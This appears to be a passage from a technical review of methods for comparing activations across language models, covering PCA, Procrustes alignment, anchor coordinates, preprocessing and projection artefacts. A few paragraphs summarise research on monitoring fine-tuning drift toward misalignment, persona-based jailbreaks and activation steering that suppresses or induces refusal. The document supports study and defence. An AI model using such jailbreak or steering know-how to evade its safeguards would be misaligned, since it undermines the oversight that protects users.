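A base model and its fine-tuned version are easier to compare because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both start with the same coordinates. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the role-play responses written by the instruct version, which is trained to follow instructions, and refitted PCA to the role averages. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. Because both versions were given the same texts, this shows that they encode role-play similarly, but not that the base model would play the roles in the same way. The two versions' averages for any one role had a cosine above 0.99, probably because the averages were uncentred and shared a large common part that raises every cosine.

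Fine-tuning can still move the activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured this drift in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning each model, they computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction was the difference between the average activations under system prompts for and against the trait. At each checkpoint, they averaged the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts and projected the average onto these fixed directions. The changes since the start of fine-tuning give seven numbers that nominally mean the same thing in every model, so drift from models of different widths can go into one table.

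The first principal component (PC1) of 48 of these drift vectors explained 78.6% of the variance. Components fitted to each model separately had cosine similarities with it of 0.81 (Qwen) to 0.96 (Gemma). The seven trait directions overlap, which could by itself produce a dominant component, but PC1 still explained 67.2% to 98.3% of the variance after correction for the overlap. In the full activation space, PC1 of the drift explained 24 to 54 percentage points more variance than PC1 of matched random data. On Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on school mathematics moved the model in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but less far. An offset between a base model and its fine-tuned version on a shared plot may therefore have little to do with the content of the fine-tuning data.

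Longer training can change the coordinates enough to break the comparison. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests this on Pythia-70m, a small language model with public checkpoints. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Its explained variance was 0.91 at one checkpoint but −0.86 when it was transferred between steps 3,000 and 143,000, which is much worse than predicting the mean activation for every token. Rotating the activations first raised it to 0.73. The result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and step 3,000 is very early in training, so ordinary fine-tuning should change the coordinates less. A researcher can check how much they changed by fitting the best rotation between the two versions and measuring how far it is from leaving every vector unchanged.

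### Procrustes alignment on matched prompts

To find the best rotation, the researcher runs the same $n$ prompts through both models and takes one activation per prompt, for example at the final token. The models may split the text into different tokens, so matching activations token by token would be harder. After centring each model on its own mean, the researcher has two tables, $X_A$ and $X_B$, whose rows correspond. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises

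$$\lVert X_B R - X_A\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R = I.$$

Rotating $X_B$ doesn't change its size, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X_B^\top X_A)$. Write the singular value decomposition of $X_B^\top X_A$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The trace becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii}$, where the $z_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $V^\top R^\top U$. None of them can exceed 1, and all of them equal 1 when

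$$R = UV^\top.$$

In the toy example, this $R$ rotates the second model's activations 90 degrees in the opposite direction, which places each one exactly on its counterpart. The researcher can then project both models' activations onto one set of components.

According to *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025), a rotation can closely align two models if the dot products between inputs are approximately the same in both. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it works less well when one model stretches a direction that the other compresses. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares rotations with linear maps that can also stretch or shrink directions.

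If the models' widths differ, the researcher can first reduce each model to the same number of dimensions with its own PCA. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) does this for five models, then rotates each one towards a running average of all five so that no single model serves as the target. However, PCA may remove what the researcher wants to compare. For example, if a distinction lies in one model's tenth component and another's three-hundredth, keeping 100 dimensions removes it from the second model before alignment. In the five-model study, the accuracy of matching prompts across models rose with the number of dimensions up to about 200, then levelled off.

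### How alignment can manufacture agreement

Good agreement after alignment is evidence of shared structure only if unrelated data would have agreed less. When there are no more prompts than coordinates, an unrestricted linear map $W$ can nearly always satisfy $X_B W = X_A$ exactly, even if the data are unrelated and however the researcher pairs the rows. With 300 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, such a map could send one model's activation for a recipe exactly onto the other's activation for a legal question.

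A rotation preserves the distances between points, but in high dimensions it can still closely align unrelated data. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular to each other and about equally long, so any 300 of them form almost the same shape as any other 300, and some rotation will place one set almost on top of the other. Adding prompts gradually reduces this chance alignment. For two unrelated sets of random data that spread equally in all $d$ directions, with $n$ much larger than $d$, the best rotation produces a correlation of about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$ between the aligned coordinates. That is about 0.27 for 100 dimensions and 1,000 prompts. Real activations have most of their variance in fewer directions, so their chance correlation should be lower.

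The alignment therefore has to be fitted on some prompts and tested on others. If the fit uses too few prompts, they determine the rotation only within the subspace they span, and its effect on every other direction is arbitrary. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes this problem in image classifiers with 512 coordinates, which it aligned in some cases using only 100 or 500 images. Held-out prompts must also be excluded from any PCA done before the alignment. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* initially fitted its PCA to all the prompts, which inflated accuracy on the supposedly held-out ones by 0.007 to 0.019.

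A flexible map can exaggerate similarity even on held-out data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) generated pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation and fitted several kinds of alignment to 50,000 points. On separate test points, the average error in the estimated correlation was −0.004 for a rotation, +0.038 for a rotation that could also rescale each dimension, and +0.063 for a full linear map. At a true correlation of 0.1, the linear map gave 0.151. With so many points, overfitting is an unlikely cause. Perhaps the flexible maps shrank the dimensions that matched badly, which would raise the average similarity.

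Another control is to shuffle how prompts are paired between the two models, refit the alignment and measure the match again. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) did this with models that predict protein shapes. After shuffling, a linear map with a penalty on large coefficients still gave a slightly positive $R^2$ on test data, while rotations gave a negative $R^2$. With the correct pairing, a rotation fitted after equalising the variances reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for one pair of models, so the match there was clearly not due to chance.

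Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned shuffling into a correction for any similarity score. They compute the score $s$ for many shuffled pairings and set a threshold $\tau$ at about the 95th percentile. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so the shuffled data must go through the same search. In each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues apply one permutation to all the layers and keep the highest score. They also note that grouped data need a restricted shuffle. For example, if the prompts include five wordings of each question, the shuffle should keep those wordings together.

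Well-known earlier work had suggested that language and vision models become more alike as they improve, and the correction weakened some of the evidence for this. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 matched images and texts. The correlation between Procrustes similarity and the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.89 to 0.39 after correction. A measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. If the same holds between language models, a researcher could expect similar prompts to be neighbours in both models, but not the overall layouts of their PCA plots to match.

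### Whether the difference is only a rotation

McCann also tested nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. In the later layers, an autoencoder trained on one copy explained less variance in the others than the mean activation would. After a Procrustes rotation fitted to one batch of text, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random: their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32.00. McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

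However, a high explained variance after rotation may mean little more than that the covariances match. In a two-layer toy model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A stricter test is whether the same autoencoder features respond to the same tokens. On Pythia, the average correlation between their responses was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, a substantial improvement that still leaves much of the difference between the models unexplained. McCann appears to have fitted and scored each rotation on the same text, but this shouldn't matter much with about 65,000 token positions and 512 coordinates.

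Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Autoencoders trained separately on each copy had feature directions that matched without rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. After a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.2. The directions may have matched because all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training.

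The experiment is good evidence that activations from separate training runs need alignment before they are plotted together. It is much weaker evidence about whether a rotation would be enough to align Llama with Gemma, because these copies also share an architecture, a tokeniser and training data, and have only 70 million parameters.

### Coordinates from anchor prompts

Instead of learning a map between two models, a researcher can describe each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a fixed set of anchor prompts. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 300 anchors from 15 public benchmarks. For each model, they recorded the final-token activation $a(z_i)$ on each anchor $z_i$ at one layer, and computed the anchors' mean $\mu$. The anchor coordinates of an activation $h$ are the 300 cosines

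$$c_i(h) = \frac{a(z_i)-\mu}{\lVert a(z_i)-\mu\rVert}\cdot\frac{h-\mu}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}.$$

Every model now has 300 coordinates, whatever its width. Rotating a model's activations also rotates its anchors, so the cosines don't change. A researcher could pool these coordinates across models and fit one PCA to them.

Kim and Han compared directions for ten attributes, such as refusal, mathematics and sentiment, in five models. Each direction was the difference between the average activations on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. In anchor coordinates, the same attribute's directions had an average cosine of 0.79 between pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Between Gemma and those four, the average was 0.19. Among the four, cosines ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 for mathematics and from 0.41 to 0.72 for science. Gemma's direction for factual questions had slightly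 negative cosines with the other four models' directions for it.

Unrelated directions could have similar anchor coordinates if the anchors differ mainly in one respect in every model, such as their format, so zero is not necessarily the right baseline for these cosines. The researcher can check this by comparing directions for different attributes across models, or by shuffling the order of the anchors in one model. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise the similarity between families, which probably inflated the 0.79.

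Their classification test depends less on that choice. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten attributes from the anchor coordinates of four models, then tested it on the fifth. The average accuracy was 0.83 when the fifth model was not Gemma and 0.16 when it was (guessing would give 0.10). The layer five-eighths of the way through every model worked slightly better overall than the layers they had selected. With Mistral held out, accuracy was 0.832 with 75 anchors and 0.843 with 600, so the method doesn't need many anchors. However, most of the attributes come from different benchmarks, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the kind of text instead of the attribute. For instance, the positive examples for toxicity are online comments, while those for mathematics are word problems.

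Kim and Han also converted the average refusal direction from the other four models into Mistral's activation space and added it during generation. Going from the most negative to the most positive strength raised the measured refusal rate by 0.22, compared with 0.31 for Mistral's own refusal direction and 0.03 for a random direction. On XSTest, a separate set of prompts, the increases were 0.46 for the transferred direction, 0.55 for Mistral's own and 0.02 for the random one. Their scorer counted a response as a refusal whenever a safety classifier judged it safe, so harmless answers also counted. The gap between the transferred and random directions still suggests that the transferred one carries relevant information.

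The conversion back is only approximate. If the rows of $\hat A$ are the centred anchor activations, each scaled to length 1, then converting a direction $v$ to anchor coordinates and back gives a multiple of $\hat A^\top\hat A v$. This exaggerates the parts of $v$ along directions in which the anchors vary a lot, and it removes any part outside the span of the anchors, which has at most 299 dimensions.

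### Comparing components by their scores on the same roles

In the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues had three models play the same 275 roles and ran a separate PCA in each model's activation space. They then computed the cosine between each component and each role's average activation. These cosines, called loadings, give each component a list with one entry per role rather than one per model coordinate, so they could correlate the lists between models of any width.

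The role averages came from 1,200 responses per role. Another language model classified each response as fully in role, somewhat in role or not in role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for fully and somewhat in-role responses separately and kept each average that had at least ten responses, so one role could supply two vectors. Of the three models, Gemma 2 27B required 4 components to reach 70% of the variance, Qwen 3 32B required 8 and Llama 3.3 70B required 19.

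| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | close to zero |

PC1 had roles such as bard, ghost and trickster at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Lu and colleagues interpret it as similarity to the default Assistant, the character a chat model plays unless instructed otherwise. Later components were harder to name. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 roughly separated collective beings such as a hive from individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it separated informal roles from systematic ones.

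Two models may share a direction even when their components with the same number correlate weakly. As with separate fits to one model, they could share a plane but divide it into PC2 and PC3 differently. Comparing the first few components as a group would test this. The correlations also depend on the choice of prompts. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, no correlation on the first three components was below 0.70, and Qwen and Llama reached 0.91 on PC3.

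Similar loadings could also come from similar text, since three models asked to play a bard will probably all write something poetic. PC1 may partly separate theatrical prose from professional prose. The result for the base version of Gemma fits this explanation, since that model only read the text and still had nearly the same components. The persona components also capture at most about a third of the variance in ordinary chat responses, so even a perfect match on all of them would leave most of that variance uncompared.

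Steering tests give some evidence that the direction does more than track style. Lu and colleagues steered with what they call a contrast vector, the axis from the average role to the default Assistant. Adding it to the residual stream reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, which succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering. Subtracting it made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. Qwen tended to invent a human biography, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. Limiting how far activations could move from the Assistant end of the axis cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in the best settings, without reducing performance on the capability tests.

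The contrast vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with PC1 at the middle layer of all three models, and steering along either direction had similar effects. Lu and colleagues still recommend the contrast vector, because PC1 doesn't necessarily represent the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, PC1 didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant wasn't at either end. Limiting activations along PC1 was also less effective against the harmful prompts. The contrast vector is built to represent a chosen property, so it is safer for comparing models on that property.

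### How context moves the same words in different models

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared changes in activations instead of positions. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" the word. A word's displacement, $\phi(w)$, is the difference between its activations in one of these five contexts and in the neutral one. Across the models and layers they examined, the first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements. A plot of two or three components would therefore probably leave out most of the effect of context.

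To test whether models share this structure, they used the displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict those in another model, $B$. For a held-out word $w$, the prediction is a weighted average of $B$'s displacements for the other words:

$$\hat\phi_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi_B(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

The weight $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of $w$ and $w_j$ in Qwen. Only these similarities pass from one model to the other, so there is no map between the spaces that could overfit. Hu and colleagues used 80% of the words for the averages and predicted the displacements of the remaining 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the predictions matched the relative lengths of the displacements and their directions, after subtracting the average displacement. Shuffled weights and random noise scored near zero. In a separate comparison of the words' positions, similarity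 between models fell sharply when Hu and colleagues randomly reassigned words to contexts.

Hu and colleagues also report that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had displacements more similar to those of Qwen2.5-32B. Similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and 0.31 with model size. But several of the high-scoring models are also Qwen models, so part of the trend could come from shared training data. A correlation that excludes the Qwen models would be more informative.

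The result for Gemma 2 9B contrasts with that of Kim and Han, who found little agreement for the instruct version of the same model. Lu and colleagues also found that the larger Gemma 2 27B matched Qwen and Llama closely on PC1. The weak agreement in anchor coordinates may therefore be due to the method or the choice of anchors, rather than to a fundamentally different geometry in Gemma. For example, a few coordinates with very large values could dominate all the cosines with the anchors. Rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the cosines would be an easy way to test this.

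## What the leading components pick up and what the projection leaves out

Very large coordinates can dominate principal components as well as cosines, because PCA ranks directions by variance alone. A direction's variance depends on the scale at which the model stores a quantity, which can be unrelated to how much the model relies on it. Suppose a later layer reads a feature $f$ from the residual stream with weight $w$. If the model stored $f/10$ instead and used the weight $10w$, then

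$$(10w)(f/10) = wf,$$

so the output would be the same, but the feature's variance would be 100 times smaller. That could move it from PC1 to a component that nobody plots.

### Vector length, large coordinates and the first token

In most current models, each attention or MLP step normalises its input before using it. This removes the vector's length, so doubling an activation hardly changes what the next step computes from it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, activations can therefore become very long at little cost to the forward pass. (Length still has some effect, because an update of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one.)

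Some older models normalise after each addition instead, which keeps the lengths bounded. Sato (2026), in *Geometric Phase Extraction from Transformer Hidden States*, compared GPT-1, which normalises after, with GPT-2, which normalises before. Both have 12 layers and 768 coordinates, but the top two components explained 16% of the variance in GPT-1 and 96% in GPT-2. The models also differ in training data, though Sato found a similar gap between two OPT models.

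Across 12 models with 124 million to 40 billion parameters, PC1 explains 80% to 99.7% of the variance, and its scores correlate with vector length at above 0.96 in absolute value. Dividing each activation by its length lowers PC1's share by 58 to 94 percentage points. In order of variance explained, the remaining directions correspond to token position, how hard the next token is to predict, and part of speech.

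Although length isn't a direction, a linear score can track it if the longest activations all point roughly the same way. PC1 then lies along their common direction, and an activation's score is approximately its length minus a constant.

The first token of a text is an obvious candidate for these long activations. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports that the first token had a far longer activation than later tokens in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA, nearly any token in the vocabulary had a long activation when it came first. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), the first token's activation is typically close to ten times as long as the others. In GPT-2 Medium, its length grows from about 500 to 3,600, mostly because of one attention head. In a version of the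 model without the normalisation steps, it stays between about 300 and 500.

How much this affects PC1 depends on the length of the texts. Suppose that ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and that the first token's activation is always at the same point, a distance $R$ from their mean. In texts of $T$ tokens, the first token supplies a fraction $1/T$ of the rows. The formula for pooling two conditions then gives a variance of $(1/T)(1-1/T)R^2$ between the first token and the rest, and $1-1/T$ among the rest. The first token's share of the total is

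$$\frac{R^2}{R^2+T}.$$

With $R=10$, the share is 83% for 20-token texts and 9% for 1,000-token texts. With $R=100$, it is 91% even for 1,000-token texts. The same model's PC1 can therefore mostly separate the first token from the rest in one dataset but not in another.

Such vectors are usually long because a few coordinates have enormous values, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance on PC1, which makes explained variance a poor measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality. One autoencoder in the paper explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Both figures can be true only because the variance outside PC1 is about 0.1% of the total.

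Their autoencoders were also unstable across training runs. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model.

Vector length, massive activations and the first token may therefore all describe the same PC1. A researcher can check this by dropping the first token and refitting the PCA. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that lengths varied little in 18 models. This may not contradict the results above, because Guda's PCA appears to use one activation per prompt at each layer, so it would not mix first tokens with later ones.

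Fitting one PCA to several layers causes a similar problem, because activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) fitted one PCA to 64 points along the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted only the overall mean. The later, longer activations had more influence on the axes, and some of the movement along them could just be growth in length. Ning and colleagues scaled activations to length 1 before comparing layers, because otherwise the later layers hid all other variation.

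### Token position

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding. LLaMA instead encodes position inside the attention step, by rotating the query and key vectors that determine how much tokens attend to each other. Ning and colleagues averaged activations over many texts and over the middle layers, so that only position varied. In GPT-2, the averages formed a helix, with a clear pattern in all 15 pairs of the first six components. In LLaMA, the earliest positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, and the pattern disappeared in the later components.

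These plots show that position can create a difference between prompt conditions, but not that it dominates ordinary activations, since the averaging removed most other variation. If the plain system prompt has 10 tokens and the jester prompt has 60, the final token of the same question is 50 positions later with the jester prompt. A gap between the two groups could be partly due to position, especially if one prompt is short enough to fall in LLaMA's tail. Padding the shorter system prompt with neutral text would make the positions match, although the padding could have effects of its own.

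### Features that are simple or learned early

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether more important features account for more variance. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were independent, and the network learned to report both with perfect accuracy on held-out data.

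According to a later summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed one cluster for each of the easy feature's two values and barely showed the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

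Lampinen and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the low-variance direction mattered. Adding the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers for that feature, but didn't affect its answers for the easy feature unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the answers for the hard feature also took a smaller change than flipping those for the easy one.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap vanished. Features that were rare in the training data also had less variance, even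 when the network learned them equally well.

The bias toward easier features has exceptions. In image networks with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. In small feed-forward networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units), the harder feature accounted for slightly more variance by the end of training. In transformers, features that the model output earlier tended to account for more variance, as did features with more possible values. A dominant component, such as the one that Li and colleagues interpreted as "prompt modified", could therefore reflect the difference that is easiest to compute rather than the one that most influences the answer.

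### How preprocessing changes the axes

Researchers can remove some of these influences before fitting, but each step can also damage something.

| Step | What changes in the plot | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting one shared mean | PC1 stops pointing towards the average activation | The position of the origin |
| Scaling each activation to length 1 | Long activations and late layers lose their extra weight | Differences in strength, and the shape of paths |
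| Standardising each coordinate | Very large coordinates count the same as the others | Accuracy, if many coordinates are mostly noise |
| Whitening | Every component has a variance of 1 | The ranking of components |
| Dropping the first token | A distant group of points disappears | Information about how the model uses that token |
| Removing PC1 | Later components fill the plot | Any difference between conditions along PC1 |

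Ning and colleagues did not centre the activations because they wanted to keep the origin in place. Without centring, the method finds the leading directions of $S+\mu\mu^\top$ instead of the covariance $S$, so a large mean activation $\mu$ can determine the first direction. In the toy example with two questions and two system prompts, the first direction without centring is (0.84, 0.54), close to the mean's direction of (0.86, 0.51). The first direction's share rises from 90% to 98%, but the second figure is a share of the squared distance from the origin, not of the variance.

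Scaling activations to length 1 approximates what the next layer receives. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) shows that LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, first removes the part of an activation that is equal in all coordinates and then scales the rest to a fixed length. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, only does the scaling. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, a step that scaling to length 1 leaves out.

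This scaling appears to remove little information about grammar. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words. The best score was 0.7755 on raw activations and 0.7741 on normalised ones, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers. However, PCA cannot learn to compensate for the size of its inputs as a probe can, so the scaling could affect a plot much more.

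Scaling also changes shapes. The activations (1, 2) and (2, 4) become the same point, and a straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) becomes a quarter circle. *PRISM* limits this loss when it compares steps of a model's reasoning. It adjusts each layer separately, then divides all the layers of a step by one number, which preserves their relative sizes within the step.

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This stops a massive activation from determining PC1, but it gives a coordinate that is nearly all noise the same weight as a useful one. The result also depends on the model's coordinates, which are largely arbitrary.

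Whitening rescales the components instead, replacing each score $t_k$ with $t_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. All directions then have equal variance, so refitting PCA to the same data gives no meaningful PC1. Whitening is more useful if the researcher computes it from the variation within conditions and then fits PCA to the whitened condition means. The first component is the direction in which the means differ most relative to the spread within conditions. With fewer rows than coordinates, some variances are zero, so the researcher must add a small constant to the variances to avoid dividing by zero.

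Whitening doesn't necessarily reveal a better geometry. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, used it before aligning directions for the same concept in two languages. Alignment with whitening beat alignment without it in 50.3% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for a control that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

Dropping the first token makes no difference if the researcher uses only the final token of each prompt, but it matters a lot for a PCA over all tokens. It won't remove massive activations at other positions, if the model has them.

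### Why different states can share a point

Suppose activations vary along three uncorrelated axes, with variances of 100, 25 and 9. The first two axes, PC1 and PC2, together explain 125/134, or 93%, of the variance. The states (10, 5, 3) and (10, 5, −3) are 6 units apart, but both project to the point (10, 5). The standard deviation along the third axis is 3, so if the activations follow a normal distribution, about one pair in six is at least 6 units apart along that axis.

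The squared distance between any two activations is the sum of a visible and a hidden part:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = d_{\text{plot}}^2 + d_{\text{hidden}}^2.$$

Two points that are far apart on the plot are therefore at least as far apart in the full space. The reverse is not true, so a visible gap is better evidence of a difference than an overlap is of similarity. The same formula explains three misleading patterns in trajectories:

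- **Crossing.** If one path passes through (10, 5, 3) and another through (10, 5, −3), they cross on the plot. In the full space they may never come closer than 6 units.
- **Converging.** Let one path follow $(3\cos\theta,\,0,\,3\sin\theta)$ and the other the negative of this. The paths are always 6 units apart, but their distance on the plot is $6\cos\theta$. As $\theta$ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, they seem to merge.
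- **Standing still.** A state that moves from (0, 0, −3) to (0, 0, 3) travels 6 units without moving on the plot.

Converting a point on the plot back into an activation is also ambiguous, because many activations share the same two scores. Fernando and Guitchounts did this to test how Llama responds when they move its activations around the plane of the first two components. Their formula sets every other component to its average value. The resulting activations may be unlike any the model produces itself, so its response to them may differ from its response to ordinary activations with the same two scores.

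Projection can completely hide the effect of a condition that was not in the fit. Suppose the fitted data don't vary along a fourth axis, and a new system prompt moves every activation 50 units along it. The plotted plane holds 93% of the variance in the fitted data, but it captures none of this shift, which is five times the standard deviation of PC1. Both plotted scores stay the same, so the prompt appears to have no effect. Losses can also be large in real data, as when ordinary chat activations are projected onto the persona components of Lu and colleagues.

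The squared distance of an activation from the plotted plane is easy to compute:

$$e^2 = \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 - t_1^2 - t_2^2.$$

In this example, $e^2$ averages 9 for the fitted data and 2,509 for the new condition. Reporting this average for each condition would show that the new prompt had a large effect, but not what the effect was.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few leading components are enough for a model to keep working. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens each token attends to, by projecting all of them onto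 their leading directions during each test. They computed these directions from 1,000 training strings, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.

With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. With eight dimensions, the simplified model performed poorly on some strings with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the original handled correctly. The leading components seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting level was odd or even, but to miss finer distinctions that the original model needed for harder cases.

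Friedman and colleagues found a smaller gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the model had to copy a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

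Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The data used to fit the components may lack the variation that matters on the new data, in which case adding some of the new data to the fit should help. Or the variation may be present but too small to appear in the leading components, as with the hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. In that case the researcher has to keep more components or choose them by a criterion other than variance.

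The experiments used small models and simplified keys and queries rather than the residual stream, so we can't infer from them how many components a large model needs. Later work found related problems with other simplifications. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to a small network, then gradually rotated and rescaled the covariance of the network's inputs. The fixed autoencoder became steadily less faithful, while a version that adapted to the new data stayed accurate. This supports the first explanation, at least in a toy setting.

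*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched for inputs on which sparse autoencoders misrepresent GPT-2's residual stream. The worst errors grew in later layers, arguably becoming too large for the autoencoders to support meaningful interpretations. The inputs were adversarial, so errors on ordinary text are probably smaller.

A drop in agreement on new data can also be due to chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) accounts for this when transferring circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task, between versions of the task. It first measures how much a circuit's score varies between samples of 200 prompts from the same version, then compares the drop in score after transfer with that variation. The same comparison would be useful for a basis fitted to one set of prompts and used on another.

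### Concepts in low-variance directions

Guda looked for the directions that matter most to the next token. The prediction direction, the vector the model uses to score the token it is about to predict, was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance across prompts in all 18 models. That alone is weak evidence, since a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to them.

After removing the prediction direction, Guda disrupted the directions with the most variance, which changed the output immediately. Disrupting the next group changed the output several tokens later. The remaining directions each had little variance and little alignment with the predicted token, but the model still needed them at every step. High-variance directions matter, but a plot limited to them leaves out much of what the model uses to produce its answer.

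Acharya and colleagues examined 27 word-level concepts, such as verb endings, male and female, and country and capital, in 17 models. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words to get a direction. They then compared that direction with the variance of the unembedding vectors, which convert the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

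On average across the models, it took the leading components holding 92.6% of this variance to capture half of a concept direction's squared length. For random directions, it took those holding 75.8%. Subtracting paired words to get the concept directions could cause some of this difference, because subtraction cancels what the words share. But Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern for sparse autoencoder features and linear probes in a few models, and neither method relies on subtraction.

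They conclude from a second index, which was negative in all 17 models, that concepts avoid high-variance directions in every one. This seems too strong, because random directions also scored below zero on that index in all nine Qwen models for which they report a baseline. By the first measure, the concept directions in Llama 3.2 1B and OLMoE were no further towards the low-variance end than random ones, and those in Llama 3.2 3B were further by only 0.001.

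A more important limitation for anyone fitting a shared basis is that the study measured variance across vocabulary vectors, not across activations from a set of prompts. A direction with little variance in the vocabulary could still be PC1 of the activations if the prompts differ strongly along it. The study is therefore a reason to look beyond the first few components, but it doesn't show which component a given concept will appear in.

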